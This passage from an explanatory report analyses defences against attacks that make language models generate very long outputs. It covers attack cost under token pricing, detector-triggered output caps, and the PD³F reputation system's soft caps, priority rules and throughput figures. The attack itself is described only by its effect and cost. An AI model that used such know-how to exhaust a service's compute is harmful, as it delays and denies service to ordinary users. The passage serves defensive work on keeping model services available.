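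Pricing by token deters attackers only if they pay. Fu and colleagues point out that many providers offer free web interfaces and pay for all the computation themselves, and that many companies build free or subscription services on open models. Even paying attackers may find the price low. At the $1.50 per million output tokens that Wang, Fan and colleagues assumed, a 23,845-token output costs less than four cents. The plain-text version of their attack cost between 67 and 95 cents per run, a price that didn't cover the long delays it caused for everyone else.

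### Using a flag to set a milder limit

A detector can still be used to select which requests get a tighter limit. When attacks are rare, most flagged requests come from ordinary users, so a tighter limit does much less harm than a refusal.

Suppose ordinary answers average 400 tokens, with exponentially distributed lengths, and a detector's flag lowers the output cap from 4,096 tokens to 1,600. If the detector wrongly flags 10,000 ordinary requests, the lower cap would shorten only about 180 answers, while refusing the requests would leave all 10,000 unanswered. An attack that would otherwise reach the 4,096-token cap would lose 61% of its output.

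This calculation assumes that the flags are independent of how long an answer needs to be. A detector that responds to requests for detail would mostly flag people who need long answers, so the lower cap would cut short many more answers than calculated. Giving flagged requests lower priority would work better with such a detector, because it doesn't delay users when the server has spare capacity.

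PD³F, the reputation system that Zhang and colleagues tested on text models, combines lower priority with a soft cap. It pushes harder to end an output as the output runs further past the user's limit or repeats itself. Even a user whose score has fallen to zero has a limit of twice the average output length. If output lengths are exponentially distributed, this mild limit would still affect 13.5% of ordinary answers for a user whose score was wrongly lowered.

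In tests with a larger share of attacks than in the main experiment, adding the soft cap cut total processing time by about half on average. Adding the priority rule raised ordinary users' throughput by more than 80%.

Without an attack, the system's throughput on five of the six models was between 5% lower and 24% higher than that of a first-come, first-served queue. On the largest Llama model, throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second, as mentioned earlier. Under attack, the system raised that model's throughput from 0.16 to 0.34, counting all requests. By these figures, the model would complete more requests with the system than with the queue only if such attacks were under way more than about 58% of the time. An operator could avoid much of the slowdown by turning the system on only when the queue or cache starts to fill.

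For a robot that must decide within a fixed time, a tight limit on computation and a safe default action would work better than lowering the request's priority, because a complete answer is useless if it arrives late. The default should be chosen so that an attacker gains little by triggering it repeatedly.
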